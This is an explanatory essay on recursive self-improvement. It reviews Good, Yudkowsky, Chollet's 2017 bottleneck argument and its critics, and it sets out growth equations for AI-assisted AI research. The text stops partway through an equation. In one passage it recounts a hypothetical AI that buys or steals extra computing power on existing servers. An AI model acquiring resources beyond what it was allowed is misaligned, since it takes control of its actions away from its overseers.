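# The 2017 case against recursive self-improvement, tested against AI-assisted AI research in 2024–2026

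## Self-improving AI as an idea, and how AI systems are built today

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to produce more capable AI, which then does the same. Authors differ on how strong or autonomous the process must be to count. If each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, progress could speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computer chips stay the same. It could also stall at a bottleneck, an input or step that does not speed up and so limits the whole process. People argued over these outcomes for about fifty years with little direct evidence, because AI systems could do almost none of the work of AI research, but today's systems do a good part of it.

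### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic statement of the idea dates from 1965. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He meant a machine that far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then takes three steps:

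1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person.
2. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and the term still refers to his conjecture that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

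Most of the later dispute concerns the third step. A machine might design a better successor, but the series would slow down if each further improvement were harder than the last. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that many people had since questioned this, and he reframed the dispute as the quantitative question of whether an AI that reinvests its gains in further improvements gets a sustained return.

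Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had by then spent more than a decade on a more concrete version of the idea. Good's passage leaves open how a machine would carry out the redesign. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", which he explained as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he defined it more fully as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and think it plausible that he coined it.

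A seed AI was attractive because it could modify its own workings in ways the human brain cannot. Evolution built the brain in layers, with deliberate thought last, and people cannot reprogram their own neurons. A seed AI would have a complete but weak mind from early on, and its builders could apply whatever intelligence it had to improving its own parts. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to understand only small pieces of itself and to improve them against simple performance measures that its programmers supplied. Making the code run faster, as an optimising compiler does, would be a tiny step because it leaves the program's organisation unchanged. True recursive self-improvement would come only after the system had reached general intelligence.

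In one scenario that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals a great deal of extra computing power on existing servers. Neither requires building a chip factory first, so the gains could come quickly.

### How developers make a language model

The present debate centres on large language models, whose abilities come from training rather than from hand-written program code. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training feeds the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The model's abilities are stored in these weights, which engineers cannot read line by line as they would a program. To get a better model, a person or a machine mostly has to change the process that produces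 the weights and run it again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by international experts, divides that process into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect training data, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. They also try to cover a wide range of subjects and sources.

Pretraining comes next. The network trains on billions or trillions of examples. A text model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from what precedes it, and to do this well it has to learn grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very good at following instructions.

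Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples of the intended task. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour, which synthetic data (examples generated by algorithms or simulations) has begun to reduce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

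Developers evaluate the model as they train it. They give it sets of test tasks, see where it fails, adjust the training and test again, until it meets their specification. Researchers can use the same tests to compare training methods.

However, researchers make most of their comparisons on much smaller models, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They then estimate from the results how an idea would do at full size. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss a weakness of this method, which is that results from small experiments may not predict what works in the largest models. Some extrapolations from very small models already succeed, and more research might improve them, but nobody has enough data to know how far the approach can go.

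### The inputs, and the work an AI system can do

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Its inputs are computing power, data, algorithms and researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues also divide computing power by use, because a shortage for one use can delay the work even when there is plenty for the others. An AI system can contribute much more directly to some of these inputs than to others.

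| Input | What it is for | What an AI system can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Pretraining and post-training of the new model | No new chips; better methods that get more out of existing ones |
| Computing power for experiments | Trials of new ideas, mostly on smaller models | Better choice and design of trials |
| Computing power for inference (running finished models) | Letting existing models work on research tasks | More efficient software, so that more copies run at once |
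| Data | Examples to learn from, tasks to practise on | Synthetic examples, help with filtering |
| Researchers' time | Ideas, code, supervision, interpretation | A share of the same work |
| Algorithms | The methods of training and running a model | New or improved methods |

Algorithms are unusual among the inputs because research also produces them, and a better method remains available to every later project. Algorithmic progress means getting the same AI performance from less computing power through better methods. If a new training method reaches a given test score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

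Most attempts to automate AI R&D aim at the researchers' time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, break the work into four activities, and AI systems can take part in all of them, though unevenly:

- Coming up with ideas and ranking them. An AI system can propose hypotheses, filter them and predict which will do better in a test.
- Designing experiments. Much of this consists of writing and debugging code and preparing data sets, and here AI systems have made large gains.
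- Running experiments. A small one may involve no more than starting a program. A large training run occupies many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and intervene on the fly. AI systems might help with this, but there is little data on how well they do it.
- Analysing results. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs.

AI agents can help more with such work than a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent is a language model with added software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The agent takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects code over many steps; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A research agent also plans experiments and interprets their results. *Recursive self-improvement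 of AI research agents* (2026) cites some that carry out a whole study, from generating the idea to running the experiments and writing the paper.

An agent may do every one of these tasks competently and still work on the wrong problem. Research judgement, often called research taste, is the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its work as a mixture of engineering (code, infrastructure, oversight of training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next). It reports that its models still lag well behind people in choosing goals for both.

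### From a self-editing program to a company

When the sceptics wrote in 2017, the usual picture of self-improvement was still one program editing itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects dated quotations which show that the wording of the literature has changed a good deal since. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an early AI that designs an improved version of itself. By 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were discussing systems that could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and in 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted compounding productivity gains at the AI laboratories as self-improvement.

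Working practice moved in the same direction. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code and documents themselves from 2021 to 2023, as at any other technology company. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents also ran the code and handed hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which the company places at an unknown future date, agents would build and train a new model themselves.

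A program that edits itself could use each improvement at once, but at a company an improvement has to go through research and training first. A model helps to write code and run experiments, the experiments yield better methods or data, and these go into training a new model, which does this research better and helps to build the next one. This cycle is called the self-improvement loop. Training runs alone can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore analyses the whole R&D system rather than an isolated agent. The paper's model includes one term for the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research, and another for the fraction of the gain that remains by then.

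The "self" in self-improvement also now applies only loosely. The model that does the research is usually a predecessor of the model being improved, and people work alongside it throughout. Because people's share of the tasks is shrinking gradually, there may be no particular day on which self-improvement starts.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the models as a workforce, which grows when software improvements let the same chips run more copies or let each copy do better work. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Their account keeps the short wait for returns in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario but replaces the single program with an organisation.

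The sceptics of 2016 and 2017 were technologists who doubted that such a process would run away. François Chollet, a Google engineer and creator of the Keras neural-network library, made the fullest case in a 2017 essay. He predicted that a self-improving AI would meet bottlenecks and improve at a roughly linear pace. Nobody could then check the prediction against AI systems doing AI research. Now Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so researchers can measure how much AI speeds up the work and which steps delay it. Much of the data they would need is still inside those companies.

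## The 2016–2017 argument that self-improvement meets bottlenecks

Chollet published his essay in November 2017 as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. It also circulates under a milder title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. His argument against the seed AI scenario has six steps:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation: the body, upbringing, tools and problems that surround a mind.
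2. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself.
3. Civilisation as a whole does such work, and it has been improving itself for a long time without exploding.
4. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks and counter-reactions arise.
5. Science, the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe, has progressed linearly although its inputs have grown exponentially.
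6. Self-improving AI will therefore progress at a roughly linear pace too.

Linear progress adds about the same amount each year, while exponential progress multiplies by about the same factor each year.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage the following month in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit he helped found. He tested whether Chollet's reasons against an explosion were valid and did not try to prove that one would happen. Where he succeeds, he removes a reason to expect slow progress without giving one to expect runaway growth.

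### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet objected to the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can make as clever as they like, whatever surrounds it. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized for the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

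This step is weak because the theorem averages over every logically possible world, and most of those worlds contain no patterns to learn. Yudkowsky made the point with a coin of unknown bias. If an observer initially thinks every frequency of heads is equally likely and then sees M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is still 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability of heads is about 2/3.

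Laplace's rule gains nothing if the coin tosses are patternless, but it can learn any fixed bias. That makes it more general than a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which works for only one kind of coin. A person is more general still, and would soon notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would go on treating the coin as fair. So some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities, and the theorem does not rule out an AI more general than a person.

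That answers the appeal to the theorem, but Chollet also made a weaker claim that does not depend on it. He argued that a mind needs experience of its surroundings and cannot grow through tuning of the brain alone. He compared such tuning to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not raise the factory's output. He added that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that these children showed little about designed minds, because human children have nearly always had company and so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it.

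Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience, but argued that it may not need much. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became far stronger than any human player after playing against itself for three days.

But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A computer can simulate a game exactly and very quickly, and the rules determine who has won. Trials of new training methods are slower, and their results are less certain. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that some skills can be learned faster than humans learn them. But Chollet's claim about pace depends on how much slow, expensive experience AI research requires, which AlphaGo Zero does not show.

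### One brain and many

Chollet reasoned that a single brain cannot design an intelligence greater than its own, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so. Civilisation might manage it over a long time, with books, computers, mathematics and countless researchers. Each resulting AI would then be in the same position as a single person, able to contribute to the common effort but not to build its own successor.

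This is a weak inference from the past. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that the same reasoning would have ruled out running 100 metres in under ten seconds until somebody did it. A commenter in the thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, on the forum LessWrong, made the more general point that the reasoning would count against solving any problem still unsolved.

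Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly do not solve the major outstanding problems or live lives far outside the normal range, as they would if intelligence alone gave people power. Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little from one another compared with how much machines could differ. The mathematician John von Neumann was famously quick, but his brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky thought the gap between chimpanzees and people was a better guide, since even the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket like those that took people to the Moon. In his view, anyone who argues that machines cannot greatly surpass people should explain why the same argument does not show that people cannot greatly surpass chimpanzees.

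The chimpanzee comparison is a strong argument against the view that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, but a much weaker one about the speed of progress. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years with much the same brains, and had no rockets for nearly all of that time. They first had to accumulate knowledge and tools, which is what Chollet meant when he called intelligence "externalized".

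Yudkowsky used a chess game to argue that one AI might nevertheless do the work of a civilisation. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. The abilities of many people do not simply add up, because people exchange ideas slowly through speech and writing. Crivello's simpler point, that nobody would build only one such AI, has held up better. Once a program works, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips can support, whereas nobody can copy a brilliant researcher.

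Chollet was right that AI would come from large organisations rather than a lone mind, and companies build it that way today. But copies of an AI system can make up much of such an organisation. His observation about single brains therefore doesn't limit what AI systems can do together, and a case for slow progress has to rest on the later steps.

### The loop that civilisation already runs

Chollet argued that people's ability to design AI lies mainly in their shared tools, so the self-improving loop began long ago. Better brains would affect that loop no more than did earlier technologies that made people more capable. He gave other examples of systems whose success helps them succeed further. Better manufacturing robots can make better ones, a larger empire has more soldiers for conquest, and an investor with more money can earn more.

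Yudkowsky accepted that the world is full of positive feedback loops but thought their speeds matter more than their number. In a nuclear weapon, neutrons release more neutrons in a positive feedback loop that is over almost at once. Long experience of slow loops is therefore poor evidence about a fast one. This seems right, though it leaves open whether AI research would be a fast loop.

Chollet went further and claimed that no complex real-world system grows by the same factor in every period. This is false as a universal statement. Critics pointed to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Crivello cited output per person over five centuries, which excludes growth that comes only from a larger population.

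The world economy is also a poor model of an intelligence explosion. An economy growing at 3% a year grows exponentially but still takes about 23 years to double. Growth in output per person also reflects more machinery and longer schooling, so it does not isolate the effect of better methods being used to develop still better ones. The example shows that bottlenecks need not force a complex system into linear growth, but it gives little reason to expect doublings every few weeks.

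Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, also responded to the essay in December 2017, and he agreed with more of it than Yudkowsky did. He shared Chollet's view that people with great influence on history rarely owed it to intelligence alone. He also accepted that existing systems already improve through feedback. But he thought this feedback had been accelerating scientific progress. Computer simulations help physicists, for instance, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

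Barak expected the acceleration to continue through better tools and better understanding rather than through simulated populations of average or brilliant people. He granted that a simulated population larger and faster than the real one would speed up discovery. His examples show that scientific advances help produce further advances, which Chollet never denied. They don't show that progress is accelerating, because he offered no measure of scientific progress.

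### Bottlenecks and counter-reactions

The fourth step is the most important part of the essay. Chollet wrote that even if one part of a system can improve itself repeatedly, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. The LessWrong commenter who dismissed most of the essay called this its only valid argument against an intelligence explosion, but said it was not new because the economist Robin Hanson had made essentially the same case against Yudkowsky years before.

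Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents notice bottlenecks and work around them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in the year 1200 for lack of wheat. He also disputed Chollet's remark that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in the design of AI. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might go 50 times faster. He expected them to lose much of the gain waiting for computations, although they would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. If researchers instead thought at normal speed but had computers 1,000 times faster, he thought progress would speed up by at most a factor of five.

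If a share *s* of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes almost instantaneous, the whole goes about 1/*s* times faster. The guess of a 50-fold gain therefore corresponds to about 2% of the work keeping its old speed, and the guess of a fivefold gain to about 20%. Yudkowsky was thus assuming a severe bottleneck himself, since his example reduces a thousandfold speed-up to a 50-fold one, though that would still fit fifty years of research into one.

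Much of the dispute therefore depends on the size of *s*. Crivello offered some evidence that skilled people were scarce at the time: companies were offering AI researchers pay packages of a million dollars or more, which they would hardly have done unless a lack of talent was holding them back. This makes Chollet's remark about brains hard to defend, but we can't infer from it how far research could speed up before computing power became the scarcer input.

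This step also doesn't establish Chollet's conclusion. A fixed bottleneck limits the speed-up, but it does not turn exponential progress into linear progress. If a method's efficiency doubled every two years and research then went five times faster, it would double about every five months. For progress to become linear, obstacles have to keep growing about as fast as the ability to overcome them. Chollet expected this because of the history of science.

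### Steady science on growing inputs

Chollet judged that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics is not advancing much faster than it was in 1920. Meanwhile, the number of scientists and the computing power available to them have grown exponentially. In a later interview on the AI Podcast, he explained that he disregards counts of papers and patents, the usual evidence for acceleration, because they mostly track how many people work in science. They therefore measure the resources science consumes rather than its results.

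Chollet relied instead on a study by the scientist Michael Nielsen. According to Chollet, Nielsen listed major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years and asked panels of experts to rate their significance. If science were progressing exponentially, the total significance per decade would rise steeply, because discoveries would become more frequent or more important. Chollet reported that this total was flat in physics, biology and medicine, which means that cumulative significance grew linearly.

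Yudkowsky conceded more here than anywhere else in his reply, writing that he "broadly" agreed about recent history. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified AI, and allowed that physicists might be running out of things to discover. He gave no argument for the point about bureaucracies, so it remains a conjecture. He also gave a better explanation, which is that every new person has to start learning from scratch, whereas a computer's knowledge can be copied.

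Copying would remove only some of the obstacles that Chollet listed, however:

- Long training. An AI company trains a model once and then runs many copies, so each additional AI researcher costs no extra years of education.
- Communication between researchers. Copies of one model share their training, but they still have to pass on what they learn afterwards.
- Exhaustion of the easy discoveries. This applies to AI systems as much as to people, unless the systems can find easy discoveries that people overlooked.
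- Expensive equipment. In AI research this mostly means computing power for experiments, and more copies of a model do not create more chips.

The measurement of progress is also open to doubt. Chollet wrote that computers had become only incrementally more useful since 1992, 2002 or 2012, although transistor counts had exploded. A commenter on the LessWrong thread replied that people tend to perceive multiplication as addition, and that they value each further unit of a good less. Steady doublings of computing power would then feel like linear gains in usefulness. Experts who rate discoveries may have the same tendency. Their ratings are still better evidence than a count of papers, but flat ratings over time cannot show that every useful measure of progress is linear.

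Even if Chollet is right that science has needed exponentially growing inputs for linear results, the inputs to AI research could grow much faster than the scientific workforce ever did. Discoveries did not automatically produce more scientists. Societies had to educate and pay them, which takes decades. If AI systems do research, better AI directly increases the amount of research work available, so the results of research also add to its inputs. Growth equations can state exactly what it would take for this to overcome the growing difficulty of research, but the history of human science is not enough to show whether it would.

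### Benthall on the limits of self-modification

The condition for linear growth was already in print before Chollet's essay. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, started from a formula in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases. O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If the system puts a fixed share of its growing intelligence into improving itself, O rises linearly with I. If R is also constant, I grows exponentially.

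Benthall then let R rise linearly with I as well. The rate of improvement now approaches a constant, and growth becomes linear. A system that is twice as intelligent works twice as effectively, but its problems are also twice as hard, so it improves no faster than before. He thought such a rise in difficulty was plausible because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

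To go beyond plausibility, he looked at one ability that any intelligent system needs, the ability to predict. He asked what a system could gain at prediction by changing only itself, and he considered four factors:

- Accuracy. A system can calculate more exactly what its data imply, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- Speed. Better algorithms help until the system reaches the maximum speed of its hardware.
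- Prior beliefs, meaning those a system holds before it sees any data. A system has no intelligent way to improve these without data, so Benthall treated them as unalterable.
- Data. Better data improve predictions without a known limit, but the system has to get them from the outside world.

The system therefore runs out of useful internal changes, and further gains depend on hardware and data. If these become harder to find as the system advances, an intelligence explosion becomes unlikely. Benthall concluded that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and computing hardware.

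When Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on LessWrong, one commenter objected that he had shown only that improvement must stop somewhere, which few people dispute, and that the limit makes little practical difference if it lies far above human intelligence. Another argued that Benthall's conclusion required recalcitrance to rise at least linearly within the relevant range, and that he had given little support for this. This commenter also rejected the paper's treatment of prior beliefs, arguing that a system with limited memory and data depends on good approximations and simple models of the world, which it can learn. The commenter added that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process.

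These objections show that the paper is not the refutation of Bostrom that Benthall promised in its subtitle. He himself wrote in the text that his was "not a decisive argument". Later experience, such as the GPT-2 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, also suggests that software was not close to its limits. The paper remains valuable for stating that anyone who predicts linear progress has to show that the difficulty of improvement keeps pace with the ability to improve.

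### Cegłowski's objections and Gray's reply

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski raised several of the same doubts a year before Chollet, in an October 2016 talk that he published on his website Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. Much of the talk is about the culture of people who worry about AI, but four of its arguments bear on self-improvement. Matthew Gray answered them in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

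Cegłowski argued that the AI of his day succeeded because developers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. Once trained, such a network is opaque, he said, and the only way to "recursively tweak" it is to train it again on more data. He also compared self-improvement to brain surgery. Surgeons can't keep getting better at surgery by operating on the part of their own brain that is good at it, because brains are massively interconnected, and AI might be too.

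Gray thought AI might differ from people in this respect, because a program that found a faster way to do its own calculations could install the change, restart and immediately work better. He answered the point about opaque networks less fully, saying mainly that Cegłowski might be wrong and that even distant dangers deserve early preparation.

Current systems support part of each position. Faster software helps an existing model immediately, as Gray expected, but a better learning method usually helps only after a new training run. Cegłowski was wrong only to suggest that more data was the one remaining way to improve, since developers have also found better training methods.

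His third argument was that intelligent creatures need a long childhood, so an AI would have to learn from the world and from people at human speed. Gray replied with an estimate for a medical AI. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years. Britain's National Health Service has about that many patient contacts in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records would hold about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. This is a good reply where records already exist, but an AI system that needs the result of a new experiment still has to wait for it.

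The last of the four arguments anticipates Chollet's view of civilisation. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. Gray answered that a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, who would share every insight at once and start with all of humanity's knowledge. But the stranded designers would lack factories, machines and suppliers rather than knowledge, and a village of Einsteins on the same island would lack them too. AI systems can avoid this obstacle as long as they can make progress with existing chips.

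Gray ended by listing the beliefs his position depended on. One was that computing ability can feed self-improvement with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". He said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing this.

### Which claims evidence can decide

Three of the sceptics' claims are specific enough to compare with data on AI research.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
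|---|---|---|
| A bottleneck moves when one part speeds up | AI makes one task, such as coding, much faster, but whole projects gain far less and spend more of their time on another step | Whole projects speed up almost as much as the task does |
| Returns diminish | Each further improvement takes more research effort or computing power than the one before | The effort per improvement stays level or falls |
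| Progress stays linear | Each year adds about the same amount while AI does a growing share of the research | Yearly gains keep increasing, by more than extra chips and staff can explain |

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Bottlenecks can move from coding to experiments while overall progress still speeds up, and progress can remain exponential despite diminishing returns if inputs grow fast enough to offset the added difficulty. Evidence for Chollet's mechanism is therefore not by itself evidence for his forecast.

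Testing the claim that progress is linear also requires agreeing on a scale before looking at the results. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, efficiency grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly, so either description of the progress is correct. Neither Chollet nor his critics settled on a scale in 2017, which is one reason they could disagree about whether the same century of science showed linear progress.

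Other parts of the essay cannot be tested this way. Whether general intelligence exists depends largely on what one means by "general". The claim that the environment puts a hard limit on intelligence cannot be refuted unless someone specifies roughly where the limit is. Nor can fast progress refute the claim that some bottleneck must eventually appear, if no one specifies when it will appear or how severe it will be. Yudkowsky's side of the debate was also hard to test. He expected true recursive self-improvement only after a system reached general intelligence, so slow progress before that point would not count against him. Gray's doubling time of weeks was one of the few claims from either side that evidence could clearly refute.

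### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's essay had stated flatly that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". In the AI Podcast interview he kept this conclusion but claimed less certainty for it. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and agreed that it can accelerate any problem-solving process, but he still doubted that the acceleration would run away. He considered science a very good model of what a self-improving AI would experience, though he called this an intuition and said that it was "not like a mathematical proof of anything". He wanted to question a dominant story that, in his view, many people held as a belief system and defended as part of their identity.

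He also described the mechanism more clearly, calling it "exponential friction". In his analogy, a device has an engine that pushes harder the more the device accelerates, but air resistance still holds it to some top speed. If someone removes the air, another limit takes over, and the last limit is the speed of light. At a constant top speed the distance covered grows linearly, which fits his forecast. But the analogy doesn't show how high the top speed is, and a limit reached only after the device became a million times faster would offer little reassurance.

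In the same interview, Chollet offered an explanation for linear scientific progress that the essay's critics had not considered. He suggested that research spending adjusts to keep progress linear, because the research community expects linear progress. When people invest less and progress slows, easier discoveries accumulate and somebody steps in to make them. He compared this to a market for discoveries and ideas. If he is right, linear progress depends partly on how much research people choose to fund, not only on how hard discoveries are. AI systems that do research would be a sudden large supply of cheap research labour, which could upset that balance.

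By 2026 Chollet was working on another kind of AI at his company Ndea, which aims to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. He discussed the company in March in a Lightcone podcast interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to the episode notes, he explained why today's systems may be reaching limits and why general intelligence may require a fundamentally different approach. The listed topics include the sudden success of coding agents and the limits of language models in "non-verifiable domains", where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. They do not include the intelligence explosion or the pace of scientific progress. However, research judgement is also hard to check automatically. If language models remain weak at it while they speed up coding, it would become a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described in 2017.

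## When feedback gives linear, exponential or explosive growth

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. A single growth equation can express this balance:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+e)

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it increases, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The returns are described by e. If e is positive, more capable systems improve by a larger percentage each year, and if e is negative, they improve by a smaller percentage. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before it. The table gives four cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

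| e | Type of growth | Successive doublings, in months | Capability after 2 years | Capability after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Linear | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 3 times the start | 6 times |
| −0.3 | Between linear and exponential | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| 0 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 times | 32 times |
| +0.2 | Explosive | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 4.5 times | about 180 times |

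At e = −0.3 each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and at e = +0.2 it takes 0.87 times as long. At e = +0.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 93 months. Capability in the equation then becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects a real system to reach one, but growth could follow the curve for a long way before some limit stops it.

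Predicting linear growth is a strong claim because it requires e = −1, which means that greater capability does not raise the yearly gain at all. Diminishing returns alone do not bring e down that far. At e = −0.3, every doubling takes longer than the last, yet capability grows 54-fold in ten years, compared with 11-fold under linear growth. Economists call exactly exponential growth a "knife-edge" case, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), because it needs one exact value of e, and so does exactly linear growth. Chollet predicted only roughly linear growth, which allows some room around −1, but his prediction still requires difficulty to rise almost in proportion to ability, as in Benthall's formula.

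### Felten's almost linear model

In a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) around the start of 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten described one way this could happen, using computer chess as his example. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score about 64%. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

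Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow like T · log(T), barely faster than linear. A system scoring 1,000,000 on some scale of intelligence would improve only twice as fast as one scoring 1,000, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Yudkowsky had set out a similar case in 2013 for an "intelligence fizzle", one of three outcomes he considered.

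Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has such returns, but said nobody could know for sure. He concluded that people who expect an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

The chess record is weaker support than it looks, partly because of the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Self-improvement also depends more on the design of chess programs than on their play, and Felten himself says the algorithms improved exponentially. But people made those improvements, and their research effort also grew, so finding e requires comparing the progress with the effort behind it.

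### Thorstad's case, and how much harder ideas become

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gave a broader set of reasons to expect growth to slow. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. For example, world population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth later slowed.

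Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and those left are harder to catch. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. His example closest to AI is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. It found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, fell 18-fold in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

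AI researchers would face the same difficulty, as Thorstad notes, but that settles only one side of the balance. An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 separates the two sides:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

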